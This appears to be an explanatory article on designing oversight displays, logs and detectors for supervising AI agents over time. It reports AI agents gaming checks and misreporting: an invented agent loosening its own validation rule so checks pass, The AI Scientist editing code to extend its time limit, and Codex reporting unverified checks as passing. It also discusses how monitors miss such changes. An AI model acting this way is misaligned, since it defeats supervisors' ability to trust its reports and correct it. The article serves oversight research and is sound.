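# Designing AI oversight displays that show change over time

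## What a supervisor needs to know about past, present and future

Oversight displays are the screens, logs, alerts and written summaries that people use to keep track of automated systems. The person who reads them is a supervisor, someone responsible for noticing and correcting what a system does without doing each step themselves. Pilots and industrial plant operators have worked this way for decades. More recently, people have begun to supervise AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, files or code.

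Supervisors usually see the present state of the system, such as the current step, the current error rate, or a green or red light. A display that shows only current values is a snapshot display. Designers can add a history display, which shows how the present state came about, or a predictor display, which shows computed future values of a process. Together these cover the system's trajectory, meaning its past and expected course. Supervisors are short of time and attention, so the case for either addition depends on what they cannot work out from the present values alone.

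### An invented example: the overnight copy

Suppose a company is replacing its customer database and has an AI agent copy the records from the old database to the new one overnight. A run is one such task, from instruction to end. The agent checks each record against a validation rule and skips the records that fail. From 02:10 it skips more records than usual. At 03:30 it loosens the validation rule, and the skip rate returns to normal. The supervisor arrives at 07:00 and sees a dashboard that reads "92% complete, 0.4% skipped, all checks passing". At 08:00 a scheduled job will delete the old database.

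A healthy run, with no rise in skipping and no change to the rule, would show the same line on its dashboard at 07:00. The supervisor cannot use these three values to tell the two runs apart, because different histories can end in the same state. The 0.4% is the current rate of skipping, whereas a total for the night might have reflected the bad eighty minutes. "All checks passing" is the most misleading of the three values. It means that the records satisfy the rule currently in force, which in the unhealthy run is weaker than the one the supervisor has in mind.

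The history alone would not show whether anything is wrong. The old rule may have been too strict and rejected a batch of good foreign addresses, in which case the agent was right to relax it. Or the batch may have been damaged, and the new database now holds broken records. To find out, the supervisor has to inspect the records that the old rule would have rejected, and only someone who knows that the agent relaxed the rule at 03:30 has a reason to do that.

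The supervisor can't predict what will happen next from the dashboard either. The 92% figure doesn't show how fast the agent is copying. If the agent began at 23:00 and kept a steady pace, it has copied 11.5% of the records an hour and will finish at about 07:42. If it began at 19:00, the pace is about 7.7% an hour and the copy will finish at about 08:03, after the deletion has begun. Even a more precise measure of the copying would not reveal the deletion, which is a separate process. The supervisor needs to know about it because doubtful records can be copied again from the originals only until 08:00, unless someone kept a backup.

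The rise in skipping and the change of rule are both events, meaning changes that matter to the supervisor, judged against what was expected at that moment. If the supervisor had known that the agent would reach a batch of old duplicates at about two o'clock, more skipping would have been unremarkable, and a steady rate of skipping would have been the event.

Real runs have gone wrong in a similar way. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team was testing how well agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory's method was to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent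 the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed, so the result fell within the allowed tolerance and the benchmark counted it as correct. The team discovered the substitution only when it reviewed the agent's procedure.

A second case in the same report is closer to the loosened rule. In 2024 Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system for automating research, with a time limit on each experiment. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. Single cases like these don't show how often agents do such things, but they do show that real systems can reach an acceptable final value by an unacceptable route.

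### How people supervise agents in practice

A supervisor may look at a run while it is under way, on returning to it after an absence, or once it is over. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews of about an hour each with 17 software developers, held in July and August 2025, about what they do in practice. All of them used agents at least weekly for professional work, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The findings are therefore experienced users' accounts of their own habits, mostly from one company, and nobody checked them by watching the developers at work.

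Much of the supervision they described happens before the agent starts. Developers write standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions, and many draft a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces. This preparation also gives them expectations to compare the run with later, so they can notice when something unexpected happens.

Once the agent was running, the developers rarely watched it. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and those who opened the logs skimmed them. They were usually alerted by indirect signs, such as a run that took abnormally long or a conversation that had gone on for many turns. Both signs depend on the length of the run so far, so a display of the current step would show neither. One developer had noticed that an agent tended to start doing things nobody had asked for after half an hour or an hour. Spotting trouble did not always help,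 though. Another developer found that giving an agent the right context halfway through did not get it back on track, and that the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that live monitoring was rare because the tasks were small, and an agent that finishes quickly leaves little to watch. They leave longer and more complex runs to future research, so their interviews are weak evidence about anything like the overnight copy. People also may not be able to supervise a long run just by watching it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) drew on vigilance experiments to argue that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. Operators have traditionally been made to write a log by hand to hold their attention,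 but this does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Agents are also difficult to supervise because their plans and working context change as they work. Passi and Singh argue that the usual interface features, such as a live plan pane or a scrolling log of tool calls, are designed around what the system can easily expose and neglect what a person needs to notice. A pause button does not help a supervisor who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

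The 17 developers talked most about reviewing finished runs. A review relies on the trace, the record of a run's steps as shown to a reader, and traces are long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one geography question about the birthplaces of American presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. Faced with this kind of volume, the developers took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, and skimmed summaries. In unfamiliar territory, they trusted the agent because they had no basis for doing otherwise. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month before.

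Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair. The interviews can't establish whether the habits amount to overreliance, meaning that a person accepts a system's output when it is wrong, because nobody tested the code that the developers had accepted. But the shortcuts would miss the fault in the overnight copy, because it lies in the course of the run, and each shortcut replaces following that course with inspecting something easier. After 03:30, the plan (copy the records, validate each one) still reads well, the checks pass, and the skip rate looks normal at a quick glance.

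### Coming back to a process

Neither field study treats returning after an absence as a separate activity, although it will be common wherever agents work for hours. The supervisor who returns at 07:00 finds the run still going after seven hours of the night in which nobody watched it, and has one hour left to act. Psychologists who study interruptions use the term "resumption lag" for the time a person needs to get back to effective work. An hour may not be enough for the supervisor to find out everything they need to know.

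Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a process by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. She mentions this in passing and gives no supporting data, so it should not be given much weight as a measurement, but her explanation is more useful. She says an experienced operator keeps in his head the results of predictions and decisions he has already made about the plant, including what he intends to do next, rather than raw data. These take time to build up. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic controller has none of them, and can act only on minimal information until he has had time to check and think.

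The early arrivals had to learn about changes still in progress, among other things. In process plants, a control action may take many minutes or even hours to produce most of its effect, according to the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983). An operator who sees a normal temperature but does not know that a colleague opened a valve ten minutes earlier will misunderstand the state of the plant, even though the reading is correct.

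Bainbridge also pointed out that automation itself can hide a trajectory. An automatic controller corrects for disturbances, so if a part is failing slowly, the variable on the display stays where it should be until the failure is too large to correct. She called this camouflage, and concluded that the automatic system should also monitor for unusual movement in the variables. The agent's action at 03:30 has a similar effect. A controller that compensates for a leak at least holds the real temperature steady, but the agent changed what counted as a failure, so the skip rate returned to normal whether or not the records had improved.

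### Situation awareness and mental models

The early-arriving operators were seeking what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) defines three levels of it: perception of the relevant elements in the environment, comprehension of what they mean, and projection of their status in the near future. Each level depends on the one before it. A person who has not noticed a value cannot interpret it, and a person who has misinterpreted it will probably predict badly.

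At 07:00 the supervisor of the overnight copy has the first level in full, at least as far as the dashboard goes. All three values are in plain view. The second level is where things go wrong, because what "0.4% skipped" means depends on the rule that produced it. The third fails for the same reason, and also because neither the pace of copying nor the deletion appears on the screen. The past has no level to itself in Endsley's scheme. It comes in through comprehension, since people work out what a value means partly from how it got there. (People also miss changes that happen in front of them when something interrupts their view, a failure known as change blindness, and so even the first level is less secure than it looks.)

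Situation awareness concerns one situation at one time. People bring to it a mental model, a working idea of how a system behaves, based on earlier experience. *On Looking into the Black Box* (William Rouse and Nancy Morris, 1986) defines mental models by how people use them to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it functions and why it is in the state they observe, and predict its future states. A person can do one of these without being able to do the others. A supervisor might accurately describe the copying agent as a program that reads, checks and writes records, but be unable to explain why skipping fell at 03:30 or predict what the agent will do with the next bad batch.

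A supervisor who knows that the agent can edit its own validation rule will see "all checks passing" and ask which checks those are. If the agent has changed the rule, a supervisor who assumes it is fixed can pay full attention, read the display correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. A better display of current values would not help, but a record of the rule change would. From the record, the supervisor would also learn that the agent can edit the rule, and could take that into account on the next run.

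How supervisors acquire good mental models is a harder question. Passi and Singh include a realistic mental model among the conditions for effective oversight, and suggest that people build one by dealing with failures and learning where they tend to occur. Bainbridge likewise held that knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked, and she worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators. Both accounts imply that the better an agent works, the fewer chances its supervisor has to learn how it fails, and the easier it becomes to stop monitoring it. History displays might partly make up for this by letting people study runs they did not watch, but this needs testing.

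### What feedback from automation should contain

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, turned these concerns into design requirements. They argued that human error does not explain every failure of people and machines working together, and that many such systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate poorly. They wanted two properties built in from the start of a design. Observability means that people can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process. Directability means that people can redirect it fluently when they recognise a need to. Observability matters most here, and because it includes the future, a display that shows only what an automated system is doing now, however completely, meets only half of the requirement.

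To make automation observable in this sense, they argued for feedback that is event-based, future-oriented and pattern-based. Event-based feedback highlights changes, whereas a conventional display shows states. For the overnight copy, it would mark 02:10 and 03:30. Future-oriented feedback helps people anticipate what should happen next and when, so it would show the expected end of the copy beside the deletion at 08:00. Pattern-based feedback lets people spot something abnormal at a glance, without reading and combining many separate values. An example would be a curve of the skip rate through the night, with a hump that ends abruptly when the rule changed. The hump and the rule change could each have an innocent cause, but showing them on one time axis would help a supervisor see that they may be connected.

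This argument comes from the study of automation, not from an experiment, and it predates agents built on language models by many years. Evidence from aviation gives some support to the concern behind it. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a paper based on research, incident reports and accident investigations, identifies a recurrent scenario in which people and automation together mismanage a minor event until it becomes a larger problem. The paper treats this as a symptom of poor coordination between them. The overnight copy followed the same pattern. Nothing that happened at 02:10 was serious, and at 03:30 the supervisor could have repaired everything without hurry. It is less certain whether the remedy carries over to AI agents. In a presentation on agents that misbehave, Woods (2025) still asked how to design them to be collaborative players when disruptions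 arise.

Another task that Passi and Singh describe from the biology laboratory shows both the use and the limits of pattern-based feedback. An agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher checked such analyses with a plot of the front left and front right leg tips over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they do not, something earlier in the analysis is wrong, and he could see this at once without reading the agent's messages. But he could miss an error that shifted every label by a single frame. This can happen when an agent carelessly moves data between a programming language that numbers video frames from zero and one that numbers them from one. The code still runs without errors, and the legs still alternate on the plot.

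## Turning a log into events worth showing

A display can plot the skip rate and mark the rule change at 03:30 only if the system recorded both as they happened. It records them in a log, a file to which it writes entries as it works. An agent can write thousands of entries in a night, nearly all of them routine. The log has to hold enough to rebuild the history, and then a person or a program has to pick out the few entries that matter.

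### What a log must hold

In process mining, analysts reconstruct how work flows through an organisation from its computer records. According to Fahland's *Extracting and Pre-Processing Event Logs* (2022), each entry needs at least a time, an activity and a case identifier, which names the thing whose history the analyst wants to follow. Only the time is fixed in the raw data. In Fahland's example, a table of orders, a single row can involve an order, a user and a customer, and some rows also involve a delivery. Grouping the rows by order produces different histories from grouping them by delivery, so the analyst has to choose a grouping that suits the question they want to answer.

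For the overnight copy, grouping by run gives the story of the whole night. Grouping by batch shows what became of the records that arrived at 02:10. Grouping by validation rule gives a history of just two entries, in which someone sets the rule and the agent loosens it, and it would be hard to overlook the second. This only works if each entry names the rule it concerns. Entries also need a sequence number, since an agent may make several tool calls within the same second, and Fahland points out that entries with equal timestamps have more than one possible order. (Process miners call every row of a log an event. Most rows are nothing of the kind to a supervisor, so "entry" is the safer word.)

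A supervisor's log needs more than the process miner's minimum. For the rule change at 03:30 it might hold the following.

| Field | Entry at 03:30 | What it helps a supervisor find out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 03:30:12 | Whether the rule changed before or after skipping fell |
| Actor | The agent, with no approval from a person | Whether a colleague made or approved the change |
| Action | Edited the validation rule, with the old and new text | What exactly changed |
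| Claimed result | "Rule corrected, all checks passing" | What the agent reported at the time |
| Independently checked result | 9 of the next 1,000 records fail the old rule | Whether the report holds up |
| Plan version | Version 2; version 1 had no step for editing the rule | Whether the agent departed from the approved plan |
| Options considered and dropped | Set the batch aside; stop and ask | Whether a safer course was available |

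Most logs already have the first three fields. The others take more effort, but some real cases show why they are worth it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex five research tasks modelled on problems that developers had reported publicly. Codex did each task once on its own and once with a review tool attached, so the results illustrate such problems but can't show how often they occur. In one task, the agent had to speed up an experiment and then verify a connection to an outside service. On its own, it ran the supplied checks, saw all four pass, and reported that the verification had succeeded. With the review tool, it inspected the operation record and found that the checks had reused a stored response and sent no live request. A log of the agent's claimed results would have recorded the first verification as a success.

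Another task was to choose the threshold at which a classifier labels a case positive. The plan listed accuracy and recall (the share of true cases that the classifier catches) but didn't prioritize either. At a threshold of 0.5, accuracy was 0.70 and recall was 1.00. At 0.7, accuracy rose to 0.80 and recall fell to 0.33. The agent working alone chose 0.7 and explained its assumption only afterwards. If the log held only the chosen threshold and its accuracy, a supervisor would see the choice as a plain improvement. A log that also held the rejected threshold, with both metrics for each option, would show the drop in recall.

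However, an agent's own list of rejected options may not match how it made its choice. Options that left a record, such as a trial run or a configuration file, are better evidence. The checked result likewise has to come from a program the agent cannot edit.

### Provenance graphs

A log in time order shows only the sequence of events, while a provenance graph shows what each action and result depended on. The graph's nodes are pieces of data, actions and actors, and its arrows connect each action to the data it used and each result to the action that produced it.

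In the overnight copy, a supervisor could start from a record in the new database and follow the arrows back to the check that admitted it, then to the version of the rule that the check applied, and then to the edit at 03:30. The supervisor could also follow the arrows forward from the edit to all the records that the agent checked under the new rule. This narrows the search, but most of those records would have passed the old rule too, so the supervisor would still need to run the old rule on them to find the ones that wouldn't have.

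In one case from Sun and colleagues' Codex trials, tracing the origin of data changed the outcome. After training on 80 extra samples, a candidate model classified 90 of 120 validation examples correctly, against 86 for the baseline. Working alone, the agent adopted the candidate and reported the gain. With the review tool, it traced the extra samples and found that 8 were altered copies of validation records used to score the model. It disclosed this and kept the baseline. The scores were the same in both runs, so a chart of scores over time would not have shown the problem.

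A provenance graph can contain only the dependencies that some program recorded. If the agent read a file through a tool that does not log its reads, the arrow will be missing and nothing in the graph will indicate the gap. An arrow can show that the edit let a record in, but not why the edit was made or whether it was justified.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also support monitoring by the provider once the system is on the market, and by the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The article specifies fields only for certain biometric systems, not for AI agents. The biometric systems must log the start and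 end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Article 14 requires a provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets human overseers monitor its operation and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires deployers to provide competent human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

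None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July delayed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products under EU safety legislation. The overnight copy would probably fall outside the rules altogether, since moving a customer database is not in itself one of the high-risk uses.

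None of the three articles requires a display of change. A provider could meet the recording duty by keeping a log that nobody reads. Article 14 comes closest, because people can hardly detect unexpected performance without some idea of what to expect, but it does not specify how they should get that idea. Some engineers do interpret the Act as calling for change detection. For example, *Record-Keeping*, a technical guide to Article 12, treats drift detection on logged inputs and outputs as one way to carry out post-market monitoring.

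Critics have found gaps in both logging and oversight. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that current logs record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors but miss how people delegated the work and exercised oversight, where many serious failures begin. On this view, the actor field should also cover humans, including whoever approved a step or failed to answer a question. Telling supervisors about automation bias is easier than designing a display that doesn't encourage it, and *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance.

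### Events as departures from expectation

An event is a departure from what someone expected, so a program that looks for events needs an expectation to compare the log with. The expectation might come from the plan, earlier runs of the same task, or a model of the process.

A program can't detect that an expected change didn't happen unless it has been given the expectation. If a backup should finish by 06:00 but never starts, the log may contain nothing about it, and a program that only searches existing entries will find nothing wrong. If the program also has the deadline, it can raise an event at 06:01 because the entry is missing. Similarly, plant operators who open a valve expect the temperature to change within a certain time, and they treat a flat line after that as a warning.

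With AI agents, the expected behavior can also change during a run, because an agent may add a step such as "relax validation rule" to its plan and then carry it out. The edit at 03:30 would then match the latest plan but depart from the last plan that a person approved. The log should therefore record the plan version, and the detector should compare actions with the last approved version.

### The cumulative-sum detector

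Many important changes are small and lasting, and no single measurement looks alarming. The cumulative-sum detector, a standard tool of industrial quality control, catches them by adding up small excesses until they amount to something. In each interval t it takes the new measurement x_t, subtracts the expected value m and an allowance k for ordinary variation, and adds the remainder to a running total S:

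S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + x_t - m - k)

The total never falls below zero, so a long quiet spell does not offset a later rise. The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a limit h.

Suppose the overnight copy normally skips 4 records per thousand, which the dashboard shows as 0.4%. The detector checks every ten minutes, with m = 4, k = 1 and h = 8.

| Interval ending | Skipped per thousand (x) | x - m - k | Running total (S) |
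|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 02:10 | 4 | -1 | 0 |
| 02:20 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 02:30 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 02:40 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 02:50 | 9 | 4 | 11 (alarm) |

The cumulative sum raises an alarm at the sixth interval, forty minutes before the agent loosens the rule. A fixed limit of 10 per thousand never trips, because no interval goes above 9. A fixed limit of 6 would trip at 02:20, half an hour before the cumulative sum, but it would also trip on any isolated bad interval in an otherwise normal night.

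The settings involve the same compromise. Lowering h to 4 would trigger the alarm earlier, at 02:30, but would also cause more false alarms. Engineers often set k to half the shift they want to catch, so k = 1 suits a rise of about 2 per thousand. A smaller shift can go undetected indefinitely. If skipping settled at exactly 5 per thousand, the total would never grow, and a copy of a million records would lose a thousand more than expected without an alarm. Large jumps are detected quickly, since a single interval at 14 takes the total from 0 to 9.

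A mirror-image version, which adds m - x_t - k, detects when an expected rise doesn't happen. If the supervisor expects a batch of duplicates to raise the skip rate to 12 per thousand from 02:10, and it stays at 4, the total rises to 7 and then 14. The alarm goes off at 02:30, even though the skip rate has not changed.

S falls after skipping returns to normal, so someone who arrives in the morning could miss an alarm from the night. Suppose skipping stays at 9 per thousand until 03:30, by which time S has reached 27. After the agent loosens the rule, skipping returns to 4 per thousand and S falls by 1 every ten minutes. By 07:00 S is 6, which is below the limit, and a dashboard that showed only its current value would look normal again. The system therefore has to record the 02:50 alarm in the log as a separate, permanent entry.

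S also falls for the wrong reason here, because the agent changed what counts as a failure. The detector should instead use a measurement that the agent cannot redefine, such as the number of records that fail the original rule. That number stays at 9 after 03:30, and S keeps climbing. The expected value m needs the same protection, because some monitoring programs update it automatically from recent data, and m then shifts to match any deterioration that is slow enough.

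### Measures from inside the model

Changes in a language model's behavior over a long conversation are harder to measure than skipped records, which are easy to count. Researchers call a model's gradual departure from its usual helpful character "persona drift", and some have tried to measure it from activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it produces text.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this with three models whose internals are open to researchers: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as jester, oracle and consultant, and then answer the same questions as the ordinary assistant. They averaged the activations for each role, discarding answers in which the model had not really played the part, and subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the ordinary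 assistant. The difference is a direction in activation space, which they call the Assistant Axis. To score a new answer, they average its activations and project the average onto this direction, which gives a single number. The number is high when the model is close to its usual assistant character and low when it has moved towards another character. Plotting the number for each turn gives a curve of the conversation.

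The researchers then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another language model playing the user. In coding and writing conversations, the curve stayed in the assistant's range. It fell much further when the simulated user worked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. This pattern appeared in all three models tested, whichever of the three other models played the user.

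Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message, though each message is itself a response to the conversation so far. The content of the latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the answer moved from the previous one. These data only partly fit the word "drift", which suggests a slow movement that carries itself forward. In one conversation, the model began in the role of a dealer in inside information, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back into the assistant's range. A supervisor shown a curve of these positions would need to see the user's messages beside it.

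The curve is also an imperfect guide to harm. In a separate test with 2,750 opening turns, the models gave harmful answers more often when their first answer lay further from the assistant end, but the correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, which accounts for only roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. Answers at the assistant end were very rarely harmful. Further out, harm depended a lot on the character the model was playing. An angel and a demon lie at similar distances, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

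The axis has other limits as an oversight measure. It requires access to the model's internals, which most organisations using a commercial model do not have. The three models tested were not frontier models and did not use a reasoning mode, and the users were simulated. Lu and colleagues propose the measure as a real-time signal for deployed models but did not test whether it helps a supervisor. It would probably not have helped with the overnight copy, because coding conversations kept the models in their normal range and an agent can loosen a validation rule while still acting like a typical assistant.

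Measures based on text work even with closed models. *SPASM* (2026), a method for generating long dialogues between simulated characters, asks a model the same questions about concerns, emotions and motivations at several points in a conversation. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and plots its distance from the answer given before the conversation began. This measures how the model describes itself, which may differ from how it acts. *SPASM* also summarizes each conversation as the area under its curve. A short, large departure and a long, slight one can have the same area, so the summary loses the shape that a history display is meant to show.

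### Language models as event finders

Detectors like these require someone to choose a quantity to measure. But a change of rule may appear in the log as one line of code among thousands, and seeing that it matters takes some understanding of the task. Language models can read such entries, so they are a natural choice for monitoring other agents. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, to test how well they do this. It has three subsets of 100 examples, all from software engineering.

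SpecGAP deletes four or five requirements from a task description and leaves the finished program unchanged. The monitor has to find consequential behaviour that the description no longer mentions, such as how the program scores unanswered questions. In SilentSwap, each program contains five small changes of meaning that its existing tests fail to catch, such as replacing an exact match with a looser test of similarity. This is similar to the loosened validation rule, where all checks also passed.

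FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a programmer eventually objected to a coding agent's decision. The researchers cut off each session just before the objection, and the monitor has to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it. Only this subset requires the monitor to read how a run unfolded. In the other two, the monitor compares a finished program with its description.

The researchers also tested whether monitors do better when a program organises the material first. The program builds an evidence graph using fixed rules, without a language model. For a session, it first splits the trace into units, each with an identifier and its original position. A paragraph of the agent's text is one unit, and a tool call together with its result is another. It then groups the units that belong to the same request, so that the monitor sees the request, the actions and the agent's response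 together. Finally, it groups these by task and links the tasks, with one kind of link for order and another for explicit references to earlier work. For program code, the graph links functions that call each other or pass data along. The evidence graph is related to the provenance graph, though for sessions it mostly records order and grouping.

Eight models served as monitors, with and without the graph. All scores run from 0 to 1.

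| What the monitor had to do | Without graph, lowest to highest | With graph, lowest to highest | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: identify missing requirements | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 | 7 of 8 |
| SilentSwap: locate the changed code | 0.26 to 0.56 | 0.41 to 0.71 | 8 of 8 |
| FeedbackTrace: describe the decision | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 | 7 of 8 |
| FeedbackTrace: cite a correct piece of evidence | 0.34 to 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.61 | 8 of 8 |

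The graph helped most with locating changed code. The gains were smaller on real sessions, where even the best monitor cited a correct piece of evidence in only 61 out of 100 sessions. When three of the models read the raw trace, they did worse on longer sessions, and the average share of sessions with correct evidence fell from 0.67 in the shortest third to 0.42 in the longest third. The graph raised the share in the longest third by about 0.11.

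Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three monitors that used the graph and found that the monitors often had the relevant entries but still picked the wrong decision or described it incompletely. Better retrieval would not fix these failures, which made up all of those in FeedbackTrace and roughly 70 to 80% in the other two subsets.

The test may understate what these models can do, because they ran with reasoning switched off or set low. It is also easier than real supervision, because the instructions for FeedbackTrace tell the monitor that every session contains a decision worth raising, and the researchers kept only sessions with exactly one. Each decision was identified from a user's objection, so FeedbackTrace gives little evidence about decisions that nobody noticed, which are the ones a supervisor most needs help with. Two other language models graded the descriptions. They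 disagreed noticeably about the decisions in FeedbackTrace but ranked the monitors in much the same order.

In a further experiment, where there was not always something to find, three monitors judged 50 examples from each subset that warranted a warning and 50 that did not. On the real sessions without the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the first group and 88% of the second, so its warnings barely distinguished the two. With the graph, it flagged 94% and 84%. GLM-5.3 flagged fewer examples in both groups, at 46% and 36% without the graph and 54% and 16% with it. Across all subsets and monitors, false-alarm rates ranged from 12% to 88%.

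### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

Even a much better detector can overwhelm a supervisor with false alarms, because the events that matter are rare. In a run of 10,000 steps where 20 matter, a detector that catches 90% of them flags 18. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 9,980 steps, it adds about 100 more flags. Only 15% of the roughly 118 flags are then real. Checking them all at a minute each would take nearly two hours, but the supervisor of the overnight copy has only one hour.

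Sun and colleagues measured false alarms per session, so their rates don't transfer to single steps, but the same calculation works for sessions. Suppose a supervisor oversees 100 sessions and 10 contain a decision worth raising. At its measured rates with the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna would flag about 9 of the 10 and 76 of the rest, leaving the supervisor about 85 sessions to read. GLM-5.3 would flag about 5 of the 10 and 14 of the rest, missing almost half of the sessions worth raising. Which is worse depends on how much harm a miss would do. Before an irreversible step, such as deleting the old database, a supervisor might reasonably accept many false alarms.

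In the run of 10,000 steps, improving detection from 90% to 100% would add only two real events. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 90 false flags and make nearly two-thirds of the remaining flags real. One way to reduce false flags is to merge those that share a cause, since a single bad batch can trigger dozens. Another is to require two detectors to agree. If their errors were independent, two detectors with the original rates would together catch about 16 of the 20 events and raise one false alarm. But errors are seldom independent. Two language models that read the same trace may both miss a problem because the agent reported that all checks passed. Pairing a language model with a count of records that fail the original rule is better, because the count does not depend on anything the agent wrote.

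## Showing what has already happened: highlights, replay, change tables and timelines

A detector can pick out the few events that matter in a night's log, but the supervisor still has to notice them and work out what they mean. A display can briefly highlight a change where it happens, replay the period the supervisor missed, list the changes in a table, or place them along a timeline. The evidence on how well these work comes mostly from cockpits, simulated radar screens and drone missions. In several cases, a display meant to help people slowed them down or gave them no benefit.

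### Why people miss changes

Change blindness is easy to produce in a laboratory. An experimenter shows a picture, then a blank screen, then the same picture with one prominent element altered, and people need a lot of time and effort to find the difference. A change normally causes a flicker of movement that draws the eye, but the blank screen hides the flicker, so people have to compare what they see with what they remember. People can also miss things when nothing interrupts the view. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people counted the passes in a basketball video, and many did not notice a person in a gorilla suit who walked into view and beat their chest.

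*Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) uses these findings to explain why it is hard to come back to a radar screen after an interruption. The returning operator has to remember how things stood before, but people store few details they were not using at the time. The operator also has to work out which symbol now on the screen is the aircraft that was somewhere else two minutes ago, which is largely guesswork when the screen is crowded with similar symbols.

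The supervisor of the overnight copy is even worse off, because they never saw the skip rate at 02:00 and so have no earlier rate to compare with the one at 07:00.

### Highlights

Airliners have long used highlights to show that the autopilot has changed mode. A mode determines what the autopilot is trying to do, such as climbing or holding an altitude. The pilot selects some modes, and the automation switches to others, for example when the aircraft reaches its target altitude. On the Boeing 747-400, a green box appears around the name of a new mode for ten seconds. During that time, the pilot can see that the mode has changed without remembering the previous one. Once the box disappears, the display is a snapshot again and no longer shows that a change occurred.

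In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of twenty experienced 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots looked at basic values such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode display. They often failed to notice automatic mode changes or to check the modes they had selected themselves. Sometimes they looked at a new mode but did not understand what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour. All the pilots used the same kind of display, which highlights a new mode with a box for ten seconds, so the study can't show how many more changes they would have missed without the box. It does show that a brief highlight can fail, either because the pilot is looking elsewhere while it is visible or because the pilot sees it but doesn't understand the mode.

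### The first test of a change table

A change table is a persistent list of automatically detected changes, each linked to the object that changed. Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John developed one called CHEX (Change History EXplicit) for naval air defence. Each row gives the time of a change, the aircraft's number and a short description. When the operator selects a row, the display circles that aircraft on the map and highlights every other row about it. The operator doesn't have to remember the earlier situation and can read the list whenever there is time.

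Smallman and St. John review two experiments with CHEX in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*. In the earlier one, undergraduates monitored an airspace containing either 13 or 40 aircraft and reported the most threatening changes as quickly as they could, both while watching the screen and after a minute away from it doing mental arithmetic. One group had a map of the current situation, comparable to what navy operators used. A second also had a plain text list of changes in chronological order. A third had the list plus a red circle around each changed aircraft on the map, and a fourth had CHEX.

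With the map alone, participants correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes, and their confidence in their ability fell by 26% after they tried the task. The plain list improved performance, but participants still had to match each entry to a symbol on the map. Adding the red circles brought no further gain. The circles all looked alike, so they cluttered the map without showing which aircraft deserved attention first. On the crowded map, CHEX improved identification speed by 80% over the map alone and by 40% over the red circles. Participants who used CHEX finished more confident than they started.

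The overconfidence is a problem for designers, because people who think they can spot changes unaided are unlikely to ask for help with it.

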